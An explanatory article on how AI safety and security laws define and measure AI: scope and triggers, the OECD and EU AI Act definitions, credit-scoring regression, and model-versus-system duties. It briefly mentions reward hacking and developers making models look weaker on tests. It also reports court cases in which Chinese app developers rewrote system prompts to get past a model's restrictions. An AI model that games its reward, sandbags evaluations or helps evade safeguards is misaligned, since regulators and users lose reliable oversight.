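# Defining, classifying and measuring AI for safety and security rules

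## What a definition or a measurement does in an AI safety rule

AI safety rules are laws, regulations and voluntary commitments that require people who build or use artificial intelligence to guard against the harm it could do. A rule may require a company to test a new product for dangerous abilities, for example, or to report accidents to a regulator. The European Union adopted the best-known AI safety law, the AI Act, in 2024. Several US states have passed narrower laws, and the leading developers have published their own commitments. Rule-makers have to specify which AI a rule covers, because the term includes spam filters and chess programs as well as systems that can do a programmer's day of work unaided.

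"AI safety" and "AI security" usually mean different things, though they overlap. Safety work aims to stop AI systems from doing harm, including harm that nobody intended. Security work deals with adversaries, who might steal a model, trick it or use it to plan an attack. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", and ten days later a ministerial statement, available through Parallel Parliament (2025), still gave risks from "the models themselves" as a reason for having the institute. That June, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement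 from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the center's evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described the change as a real shift away from long-term risk and towards speed and competition. It is less clear whether the UK institute's priorities changed, and an institute's name is a poor guide to the risks its staff study.

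A government can rename a technology without changing its legal definition. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term as whatever an existing statute already counts as artificial intelligence. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions towards objectives people have set. A federal memo may therefore call a program that forecasts train delays Super Intelligence, but the new name puts no new duty on anyone. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition,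 which could change which systems a law covers.

### Scope, class and trigger

Suppose a legislature enacts a one-sentence rule requiring developers of powerful AI to test it before release. The rule needs definitions for three separate purposes.

One use of a definition is to decide whether the rule applies at all, which lawyers call its scope. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into what a rule regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from what date. In the sample rule, "AI" sets what is regulated and "developers" sets who is regulated, but both words are hard to apply. For example, it is unclear whether a hospital that adapts a bought-in model becomes a developer. A scope definition must give a yes or no answer for every program in the country, including many whose owners have never considered the question, so it should rest on features that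 a non-specialist can check.

The word "powerful" has a different purpose, which is to sort the systems within a rule's scope into classes with different duties. A yes-or-no feature is of little use here, because the drafter needs to rank systems against one another. The drafter also needs to be able to move the line between classes, since a model that led the field in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026. For this reason, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) advises legislators to fix only the outer boundary in the statute and leave classes and risk tiers to secondary instruments, which an agency can revise without reopening the law.

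The remaining phrase in the sample rule, "before release", is the trigger, which sets when the duty begins. A trigger has to be something that can be dated. A developer might let its own staff use a model in March, sell access to it in May and let anyone download it in August, and the sample rule does not specify which of these is the release. Some rules begin a duty not at an event but when a measured value, such as the amount of computation spent on training, passes a set figure, called a threshold.

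Developers also need to know in advance whether a duty will apply to them. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, describes a proposed requirement of "ex ante clarity", meaning that it should be possible to tell whether a given model will fall under a rule before anyone deploys it, and ideally before anyone develops it. The sample rule fails this requirement if the legislature defines "powerful" by test results, because a developer would have to test the model to find out whether it had to test the model. The legislature could instead sort models by something the developer knows in advance, such as the planned amount of computation, or require a cheap screening test for every model and the full test only for those that score high. Using a single number as both a class boundary and a trigger is convenient, but it makes it easy to forget that the two uses have different requirements.

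### What a model is and how developers train it

Such a test usually applies to a model. For present-day AI, Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters together with their architecture. The parameters are numbers, billions of them in a large model, and the architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use those numbers. A user feeds an input through the calculations and gets an output. An AI system is one or more models plus, at least, the software that takes in inputs and delivers outputs.

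Training sets the parameters. For a language model, it starts with pretraining, in which the model goes through an enormous body of text, predicting what comes next at each point. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of these steps, the developer has a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions.

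Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model on whole attempts at a task. The model produces an answer, a proof or a piece of software, a scoring procedure gives it a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. The reward may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether the software runs. This stage has its own hazards. Schuett lists "reward hacking", in which a system exploits a loophole in the scoring, and side effects on anything the scoring leaves out.

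The distinction between pretraining and reinforcement learning matters when measuring a model. Pretraining yields one running figure, the average prediction error, but reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior in ways this figure does not capture. Sun and colleagues point out that later training makes a model represent its original data less accurately, for example by making it far less offensive than the text it learned from, but that people in the industry still consider it just as much a model.

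### Conceptual and operational definitions

A conceptual definition explains what kind of thing a term refers to. An operational definition gives a procedure for deciding whether a particular case fits the term. Sun and colleagues use the Turing test as their example. People may argue indefinitely over the concept of "machine intelligence", so in 1950 Alan Turing proposed a procedure to replace the argument, which was roughly to test whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation.

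They define a model conceptually as the reasoning or knowledge core of an AI system, which would fit many kinds of technology, including some not yet invented. Their operational definition is the trained parameters and architecture. An engineer can point to these in a file, but the definition applies only to neural networks. They accept that the operational definition will become outdated sooner, and keep the conceptual one as a guide for rewriting it.

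For the sample rule, a conceptual definition of "powerful" might be "able to contribute to harm on a large scale", which nobody could enforce directly. An operational definition might be "trained with more than a stated amount of computation" or "scores above a stated mark on a stated test". Either operational definition could be clear and still cover the wrong models.

AI is hard to define partly because people define it for different purposes, which Maas divides into building it, studying it and regulating it. Researchers who want to build AI use a definition to set out the scope and long-term goals of their field. Those who study its effects on society need a definition that includes the people and institutions around the system. Regulators need a description to which a legal duty can attach, and Maas thinks a system's impacts and capabilities usually serve this purpose better than its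 internal design.

Problems arise when a definition moves from one use to another. Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers prefer to define AI by technical function, while policymakers tend to define it by comparison with humans. That comparison may turn policy towards future threats. Maas also warns that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning. If a legislature borrows "frontier AI" from specialists without defining it, a judge may interpret the term differently.

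### Schuett's criteria for a legal definition

Schuett drew six criteria from EU and US legal principles and from good drafting practice. The table's last column applies them to the words "powerful AI" in the sample rule.

| Criterion | What the definition must do | Where it comes from | "Powerful AI" as a test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality | A world-beating chess program is powerful |
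| Not under-inclusive | Take in every case the rule is meant for | Effectiveness | A small model skilled only at designing toxins may not seem powerful |
| Precise | Allow a clear decision in each case | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine | No visible line between powerful and ordinary |
| Understandable | Follow natural usage, so that non-experts can apply it | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine | Readers may picture robots from films |
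| Practicable | Allow a decision with little effort, from information usually at hand | Good legislative practice | No ordinary company record settles it |
| Flexible | Survive technical progress | Good legislative practice | Passes easily |

The sources of these criteria differ in legal force. A US court can strike down a statute so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in 1926, whereas an impracticable definition is only bad drafting. The criteria also conflict with each other. Replacing a number with "state of the art" keeps a definition from going out of date but makes it less precise.

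Schuett graded existing definitions of AI against this list and found that they clearly met only one requirement, flexibility. Defining AI as the ability to achieve goals includes game-playing programs that need no regulation. It also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal, even though that failure makes it more dangerous. The Turing test excludes self-driving cars too, because they do not converse, and courts could not run it in every case. Schuett concluded that policymakers should not use the word "AI" to set the scope of a rule, and should instead name the sources of risk: a technical approach, an application, a capability, or preferably a combination, such as facial recognition for law enforcement based on a particular kind of machine learning. Schuett thought the EU was already close to this approach in 2021, because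 its draft AI Act had a general definition that was an "empty shell" and put the substance in two annexes, one on techniques and one on high-risk uses.

Lawyers could reply that statutes are full of imprecise words and courts still manage to apply them. Schuett answers that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is an especially vague term, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. That is fair, although some scholars would rather have judges solve it case by case, and Schuett allows that this preference may reflect legal tradition.

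Some parts of Schuett's proposed remedy have held up better than others. Schuett suggested that a rule might single out reinforcement learning, but developers now use that technique on most leading language models, so the criterion would exclude few of them. Schuett considered capabilities precise because many are binary, such as whether a robot can handle physical objects. But the ability to help someone make a biological weapon is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a test and a passing mark. Schuett's definition of recursive self-improvement, an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly, is too broad, since a chess program that learns by playing against itself would meet it.

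Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make the same argument with military examples in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Software that summarises intelligence reports, a weapon that steers itself and a planner for supply convoys are all called "military AI", but an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others. They want debates and rules to name the kind of system and its use. This is good advice for systems built for one task, but it helps less with a general-purpose model, which may do all three jobs.

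### Proxies, benchmarks and Goodhart's law

A definition can be precise and practicable and still miss its purpose, because drafters can seldom define the thing they care about. Legislators care about danger, but they write down a proxy, something measurable that they expect to accompany it. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose proxy was wrong from the start or has since become a poor match for the goal.

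US export controls of the 1990s show how a threshold can drift out of date. To keep powerful computers from adversaries, officials set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls became less effective at stopping adversaries while they hampered American manufacturers. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows how wording can create a loophole. Its drafters wanted no weapons of mass destruction in space and banned placing them "in orbit". This did not rule out a Soviet system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

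The most common proxy for an AI system's ability is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Maas collects several doubts about benchmarks. One is that passing a test made for people, such as the bar exam, may not mean the same thing for a machine. Another is that a scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, errors are independent, and only a complete solution earns credit. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems, and one that does so 95% of the time solves about 60%. A regulator who had tied a duty to a score of 50% would have had little warning before a model crossed it.

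People also respond to being measured. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in a wording that Marilyn Strathern published in 1997 and that FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* quotes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam results are a reasonable sign of what pupils have learned, as long as the results have few other consequences. Once a school's funding depends on its pass rate, teachers drill pupils on past papers and steer weak pupils away from the exam, and the rate goes up while the pupils learn no more than before. An AI developer that gains from a high score can train its model on tasks resembling the benchmark. If a high score brings burdensome duties, the developer may be tempted to make the model look weaker than it is. A drafter can answer drift by scheduling revisions of the number, as the export-control officials were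 forced to do anyway, but developers can game a revised number just as easily. Using test questions the developer has not seen helps more against gaming.

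## The legal tests for an AI system

The EU and the US federal government both define AI with wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The US definition follows the OECD's 2019 text, and the EU's follows a 2023 revision. The two texts look similar, but their differences affect which programs each law covers.

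### The OECD definition and its revision

*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) prints the two texts together. The 2019 text defines an AI system as a machine-based system that influences a real or virtual environment by making predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of "human-defined objectives".

In 2023 the OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" in its definition of an AI system. A programmer can state a goal, for instance as a quantity for the system to maximise, but a system may also acquire unwritten goals from its training data. The change is useful for safety rules because safety researchers worry about AI systems that pursue goals nobody chose, and under the older wording a developer could try to argue that such a system was not legally AI.

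In 2023 the OECD also changed how its definition describes an AI system's production of outputs, replacing "makes" from the 2019 version with "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate". Almost any program makes outputs, so the new verb is there to separate AI from other software.

The revised text also adds "content" to the list of outputs. Bezerra and colleagues fault the 2019 list for leaving out generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound, and they consider the addition a real improvement. The old list technically covered language models, because they produce text by making one prediction after another, but a drafter would be unwise to rest the legal status of the best-known AI products on that reading.

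The 2019 text mentioned only autonomy, while the revision describes AI systems as varying in autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that some keep learning while people use them and others don't change after release.

### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) recounts that the annex of techniques in the EU's 2021 draft AI Act included general statistical and optimisation methods. Critics objected that this would cover a great deal of conventional software. The Council, which represents the member states, then proposed replacing the annex with two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Its draft named logistic regression, a common statistical method, as a form of machine learning. The final Act has no list of techniques, and its Article 3(1) closely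 follows the OECD's 2023 wording.

The definition took effect on 2 February 2025. Four days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, released guidelines on how to apply it, which a law blog reproduced as *Text of EU Commission Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission divides the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements.

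| Element | Status | How the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Necessary | Any hardware and software that computes, including quantum and biological computers |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Necessary | Some independence from human control; a system that needs a person to type in the data can still qualify |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Optional | Learning while in use; the article says only that a system "may" have it |
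| Explicit or implicit objectives | Necessary | Goals in the code, or goals an observer could deduce from the system's behaviour |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Necessary | The builders used machine learning or a logic- and knowledge-based technique |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Necessary | Any of these types of output |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Necessary | Effects on objects, data flows or other software |

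A system need not have every element throughout its life. An element may be present while developers build the system and absent once people use it, or the reverse.

Most of these elements exclude very little. A payroll program runs on a machine, calculates deductions without a clerk's help, has an objective and changes bank balances. Poretschkin and Naeven therefore agree with the legal scholar Philipp Hacker that inference distinguishes AI from other software under the Act. Autonomy adds little as a second test. The Commission at one point describes an autonomous output as one that no human has "exactly specified", which would exclude programs that only follow human-written rules. That reading makes autonomy nearly the same as inference, while ordinary automation satisfies the looser reading.

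### How the Commission reads "infers"

In statistics, inference means drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. Machine-learning engineers use the word for running a trained model on a new input. In Recital 12 of the Act, it covers both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability to derive models or algorithms from data.

The Commission focuses mainly on how developers build the system. It notes that the article's phrase "infers how to generate outputs" is broader than inferring the outputs themselves. The test therefore depends on where the rules that connect inputs to outputs came from. A system passes if a machine-learning technique derived these rules from data, or if experts encoded their knowledge as facts and rules and the system reasons from these to conclusions. It fails if people alone defined the rules and the software merely executes them.

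The Commission then excludes four groups of systems:

- Systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation, such as a learned shortcut inside a physics-based weather simulation.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or charting past sales.
- Classical heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by a hand-written formula.
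- Simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

These are sensible examples of software that few people would want to regulate as AI, but no single principle connects them. The Commission excludes simple predictors "due to [their] performance", even though some technically use machine learning. For optimisation, it suggests that long-established use indicates basic data processing. Age is a poor criterion, since expert systems, which the Commission counts as AI, have been around since the 1970s. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI, but excludes a chess program that works by search. A satellite operator's machine-learning model that predicts network traffic and allocates bandwidth falls outside the definition, while a model that predicts energy consumption from smart meters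 falls inside it. The Commission might say that the satellite model only matches established methods, but then a better version could become an AI system without any change in technique.

### Four cases

A spreadsheet formula that multiplies hours by an hourly wage is not an AI system, because a person wrote the rule. The Commission also lists standard spreadsheet software as an example of basic data processing. The classification is less certain if the spreadsheet fits a trend line to past sales and extends it into next year, because the software then derives the slope from data.

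A large language model, together with the software that accepts prompts and returns text, is clearly an AI system. It learned the rules by which it answers from an enormous body of text during training; its developers did not write them. Its parameters may stay fixed after release, but adaptiveness is optional. A small spam filter trained on labelled emails also qualifies because it learned its rules from data, and it is one of the Commission's own examples. The test therefore covers both the strongest model and a spam filter, which is acceptable for an outer boundary but does not help decide which systems are dangerous.

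A rule-based expert system is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital's specialists dictate several hundred rules, such as one that connects fever and a stiff neck with possible meningitis, and a program applies them to each patient's symptoms. The Commission calls early expert systems for medical diagnosis a prominent example of AI. But recital 12 excludes systems that merely execute rules defined by people, and people defined every rule in this one. One can reconcile the two by looking at the program's design. If the rules are stored as a body of knowledge and a separate engine works out which ones to combine, the program reasons from encoded knowledge and is probably AI. If a programmer has written the same rules as a fixed sequence of if-then statements, it probably isn't, even though both programs could give every patient the same diagnosis. The Commission also mentions "non-AI medical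 device expert systems" elsewhere, without explaining what sets them apart.

Logistic regression for credit scoring is the case that lawyers and banks have argued about most. A bank uses it to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Each fact about the applicant (x₁, x₂ and so on) has a weight, and the formula adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

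P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

People choose the form of this equation, and a computer finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the record of past loans. The AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, so the bank may face extensive duties if its method counts as AI.

Paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines excludes systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression", because these models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". Poretschkin and Naeven find this confusing for two reasons. First, Recital 12 treats the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, so a model that can infer cannot also be basic. Second, regression is not normally used to improve or accelerate optimisation. Fitting a regression model involves optimisation, but so does training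 a neural network. One can read the paragraph as excluding regression models generally, or hold that fitting numbers to data already counts as deriving a model from data. The Council's earlier draft supports the second reading, though the EU did not keep the draft's list.

### Two scorecards with nearly the same results

Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how much data shape the steps from input to output. At level 0, people have fixed every step, as in the wage formula. At level 1, which includes plain logistic regression, people fix the form of the equation and data determine its numbers. At level 2, data also determine which options are used from a list people made beforehand, such as which facts about a borrower to include. At level 3, an algorithm builds the structure itself, for example by growing a decision tree, a branching series of questions that separates defaulters from other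 borrowers. At level 4, which includes large language models, the system also learns its own way of representing the input. The researchers are confident that level 0 falls outside the Act and that levels 3 and 4 fall inside, but consider levels 1 and 2 unclear. They leave out expert systems because the scale grades only learning from data.

They then built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For one scorecard, an algorithm divided facts such as monthly income into bands and an automatic procedure chose which facts to keep. For the other, a person did both by hand, using summary statistics. Logistic regression set the final weights in each.

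The two scorecards gave very similar results. On the automated scorecard, an applicant with no recent payments between 30 and 59 days late gets 8 points, and one with a single such payment gets minus 13. The handmade scorecard gives 8 and minus 14. Every 20 points double the odds of repayment, so one late payment roughly halves those odds on either scorecard. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, either scorecard rates the defaulter as the greater risk about 85% of the time. But Poretschkin and Naeven put the automated scorecard at level 3 and the handmade one at level 1, so the first is an AI system and the second may not be.

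This classification assumes that the most data-driven step determines the level of the whole system, a rule the researchers introduced themselves. The rule is reasonable because anyone who looked only at the final regression would miss the algorithm that drew the income bands. In the researchers' view, the system stays at level 3 if a person merges two similar bands, but it loses its capability to infer if a person replaces all of the algorithm's bands. A bank might therefore avoid the Act by having an analyst redraw all the bands, which would not benefit the applicants it turned down.

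Banking supervisors have not settled the matter either. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI's impact on banking*, a European Central Bank (ECB) newsletter, that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression is AI under the Act. The dispute may affect fewer banks than it seems, because the 13 banks they studied mainly used models built from decision trees, which are AI on either reading. But the supervisors had chosen banks that reported using AI, so the sample is weak evidence about banks that rely on older methods.

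The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* asked lawmakers to exclude linear and logistic regression from the high-risk class when lenders use them alone for credit scoring. It argued that anyone can trace how such a model reaches its result and that banks already face close supervision. The first argument is good, although a transparent scorecard can still treat people unfairly. The second is weaker because banking supervisors mainly oversee the soundness of banks and, as the opinion itself notes, generally cannot pursue breaches of the AI Act.

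The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) still gives the definition of an AI system with its original opening words, and ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, has called the unchanged definition "a major source of uncertainty". Keeping the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged would not necessarily mean refusing the ECB's request, because lawmakers could also meet it through the high-risk list or the guidelines.

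### Whether the vagueness matters

The Commission rules out any "automatic determination" of what is an AI system and wants each system to be assessed by its own characteristics. This keeps the definition flexible, but companies can't be sure in advance whether it covers their systems, and a legal duty should give them that certainty.

The Commission's main defence is that whether a system counts as AI rarely affects a firm's duties. The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. The heavy duties apply to narrow classes, chiefly prohibited practices and listed high-risk uses, and general-purpose AI models have a separate chapter. A firm that cannot tell whether its stock-forecasting tool is AI usually does not need to settle the question, because the Act would impose no duties for the tool either way.

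This reply works for most software, including the largest language models, which nobody doubts are AI. It fails when an old statistical method is put to a high-risk use. Credit scoring is already on the list of such uses, so the definition alone may determine whether a lender has extensive duties under the Act or none. It also leaves out the work a company must do to find out which of its programs are in a regulated class. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, so there is still some time to clear this up.

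### The US definition and "Super Intelligence"

The US statutory definition, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research. Congress kept the OECD's older formula, which refers to human-defined objectives and does not mention content. It also specified that AI systems use inputs to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options. President Biden's 2023 order on AI repeated this wording, as Bezerra and colleagues show, and a January 2025 order adopted it by reference (Federal Register, 2025).

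The results for the four cases differ somewhat from those under the EU definition. Logistic regression fits better, because an automated analysis turns loan records into a model and the statute makes no exception for long-established methods. The hospital's expert system fits less well, because its knowledge came from specialists rather than an automated analysis. A language model qualifies if its text is treated as a series of predictions. The wage formula should not qualify, because it involves no automated analysis, though the statute's first sentence, read alone, might cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. A definition this broad does little harm in a law about research programmes, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who must test a product before release.

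This definition also sets the meaning of "Super Intelligence" in Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that agencies must use the new name in future letters, reports, websites and policy documents as far as the law permits, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old one. Wiley warns that federal vocabulary could diverge from the terms in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

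The order's request for a new legal definition could have a larger effect, because the draft that the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, must submit may also change the statutory definition of AI. Stanciuc reported a 60-day deadline for this task, which ended on 28 November 2026. No proposal appears to have become public by 5 December, but one may exist, since Wiley describes a duty to submit the draft and does not mention a duty to publish it. Congress would have to enact any new definition before it could change the scope of a federal statute.

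### A scoring framework for definitions

Bezerra and colleagues want drafters to test a definition before it is enacted. Their framework, VADER (short for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation"), has seven premises. A definition should avoid naming technologies that may become obsolete, favour no part of the market, and use unambiguous and objective terms. It should also exclude work outside computing, exclude computing that is not AI, and include all AI techniques. The framework includes examples for checking the wording against these last three requirements.

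A definition that meets all seven premises is rated "appropriate for regulation". One that favours part of the market or covers things that are not AI is rated "critical risk", and one that has only other faults is rated "revision needed". Bezerra and colleagues rate the OECD's 2019 text a critical risk because a thermostat or the mechanical governor of a steam engine could count as a machine that makes decisions influencing a real environment. They give the 2023 text the same rating because they think the word "infers" does not exclude such devices. They are inconsistent about the EU's 2021 draft, which they rate "revision needed" in their table, although they report critical faults in every country's proposal in their introduction.

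Trying out examples helps, and a drafter who had tried the two scorecards might have written a clearer guideline. But the scores depend on which errors are judged worse. VADER rates covering too much as a critical fault and missing some AI as a lesser one. That suits someone who wants to protect ordinary software from regulation, but a legislator worried about catastrophic accidents might consider missing some AI the worse fault.

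The remedy Bezerra and colleagues recommend, a list of techniques that only AI systems use, is also doubtful. The EU tried a list and dropped it, and a list of current techniques is hard to reconcile with the framework's own premise about obsolescence. Someone would also have to decide whether logistic regression belongs on the list. Bezerra and colleagues would exclude statistical methods that assume a fixed form for the data and include methods that learn the form, which would probably put the handmade scorecard outside the definition and the automated one inside.

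### Naming the kind of system instead

Wood and colleagues avoid much of this problem by proposing to drop the word "AI" from debates and rules as far as possible. They still need a working definition for their survey of military systems, so they use one from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which AI learns from data and improves its own behaviour. That definition is narrower than the EU test and would probably exclude the hospital's expert system.

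Examples from Wood and colleagues show that a rule has to name the use as well as the technique. GAMECHANGER, a US Defense Department tool, uses a large language model mainly to find relevant policy documents, and they see few problems with it. They are much more critical of office assistants that use similar models to write reports, because these can invent facts or replace a legal term with one that only seems to mean the same. A rule for "large language models" would treat both kinds of tool alike.

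For lending, this approach would mean a rule on automated credit scoring that did not mention AI. The same duties would then apply to both scorecards, and lawmakers could address the ECB's point about transparency directly by requiring lenders to explain their scores. This seems better than asking whether a regression infers. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a rule would have to name the kind of model instead, but "large language model" covers both a small model that runs on a phone and the most capable ones.

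## Model, system or company: what a safety duty attaches to

Suppose a chatbot gives a user working instructions for making a nerve agent. The fault may lie in the model, which learned the chemistry from its training text but never learned to refuse. It may lie in the surrounding software, if a business that rents the model told it to answer every chemistry question and turned off the filter that checks its answers. Or it may lie with the developer, if its testers found the problem and a manager released the product anyway. In each case, a different person could have prevented the chatbot from giving the instructions.

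A safety duty does little good unless whoever bears it controls the part that failed. A business that rents a model cannot retrain it, and a developer that releases its model for download cannot make users keep a filter on. The EU AI Act therefore gives some duties to providers of general-purpose AI models and others to providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act defines an AI system in Article 3(1) but has no general definition of an AI model.

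### How the word "model" changed its meaning

Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers for definitions of AI models and systems, kept 37, and read more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model, and many of those described a model only by its place in a system.

Most of the official wording comes, through the OECD, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In its 2009 edition, a model is a program's knowledge of how the world works. A delivery robot might use one to predict that a locked door will stay shut when pushed, while another part of the robot decides where to go. The OECD kept this division in 2019, with a "model" that represents the environment and an "operational logic" that turns inputs into outputs.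 In 2022 it merged the two under the name "AI model" to simplify its framework. By 2024 a single OECD memorandum described a model as a component of a system, as a representation of something, and as any function from inputs to outputs.

The older meaning fits a large language model badly, because the language model itself makes the decisions. The OECD could be less precise, since it said expressly that its definition of an AI system did not address liability. The AI Act does allocate duties, so which part of a product is the model matters much more there.

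### Sorting the parts of a chatbot

Sun and colleagues propose an operational definition that covers trained parameters and their architecture. They include the architecture because parameters produce nothing without it. The test for any part of a product is whether it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The table applies this test to five parts of a typical chatbot.

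| Part | What it is | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each conversation | No, it is text |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A small set of extra trained numbers that adjusts a finished model | Yes |
| Retrieval database | Documents that the system looks up while answering | No, it is data |
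| Output filter | Software that checks answers before the user sees them | No if people wrote its rules; disputable if it is itself trained |

Sun and colleagues classify filters inconsistently, saying at one point that a trained filter may belong to the model and later treating filters as part of the surrounding system. Another of their rules seems to resolve this. It counts trained parts as one model if they work together to produce a single output and cannot do so separately. An adapter cannot work without the model it adjusts, so the two are one model. A filter that can grade any text works by itself, so it is better to call it a second model inside the same system.

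The distinction between a model and its database can determine what a company may keep selling. Clearview AI, a US company, built a face-search engine from billions of photographs on the web. A US settlement restricted access to Clearview's database of faceprints but left the company free to sell the recognition algorithm. European regulators, however, objected to the whole process.

Under this test, a company that trains an adapter to make a chatbot flirt has changed the model, but a company that gets the same result with a system prompt has not. A duty on model providers could therefore apply to the first company but not the second, although their users would notice no difference. Sun and colleagues accept that their definition identifies which part someone changed, but not whether the change is large enough to create a new model. Under the EU's guidance on modified models, that depends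 on how much computation the change used, but a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

Developers don't consistently distinguish models from systems either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters that are part of the product rather than the model. Sun and colleagues recommend that a company selling a model bundled with other components should still have a model provider's duties. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could avoid those duties by adding a filter.

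### AlienChat and ChatGPT in Italy

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app that connected to a foreign language model and charged for membership. It had about 116,000 registered users and took in 3.63 million yuan, roughly half a million dollars, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). The police sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 29% of the chats as obscene. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

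The developers argued that the language model could already write such text and that their app only gave users access to that ability. The court focused on what they had added, especially the system prompts they had written and rewritten to get past the model's restrictions. A system prompt is outside the model, so Sun and colleagues agree with the court that the system's developers were at fault.

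The boundary had little effect on the outcome, however. If the developers had trained an adapter for the same purpose, they would have changed the model itself and been just as much to blame. The deciding factor seems to have been their control over the app's behaviour, and another Chinese court has relied on control openly. An article in China's Legal Daily, *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报, 2026), describes six people in Yuyao who broke a model's safeguards and sold sexual chats and pictures. They pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output.

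Chinese officials found it harder to say what AlienChat's developers had done with that control. The charge kept changing, as the Beijing News reporter 刘 (2026) shows in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. The police detained one developer for producing obscene material, the prosecutors charged him with disseminating it, and the trial court convicted him of producing it. The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to await expert opinions on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). On 3 December the appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating, but left the sentences as they were. Press accounts of the verdict do not give the court's reasons. The two developers built the system, which fits "producing", and also ran the service, which fits "disseminating".

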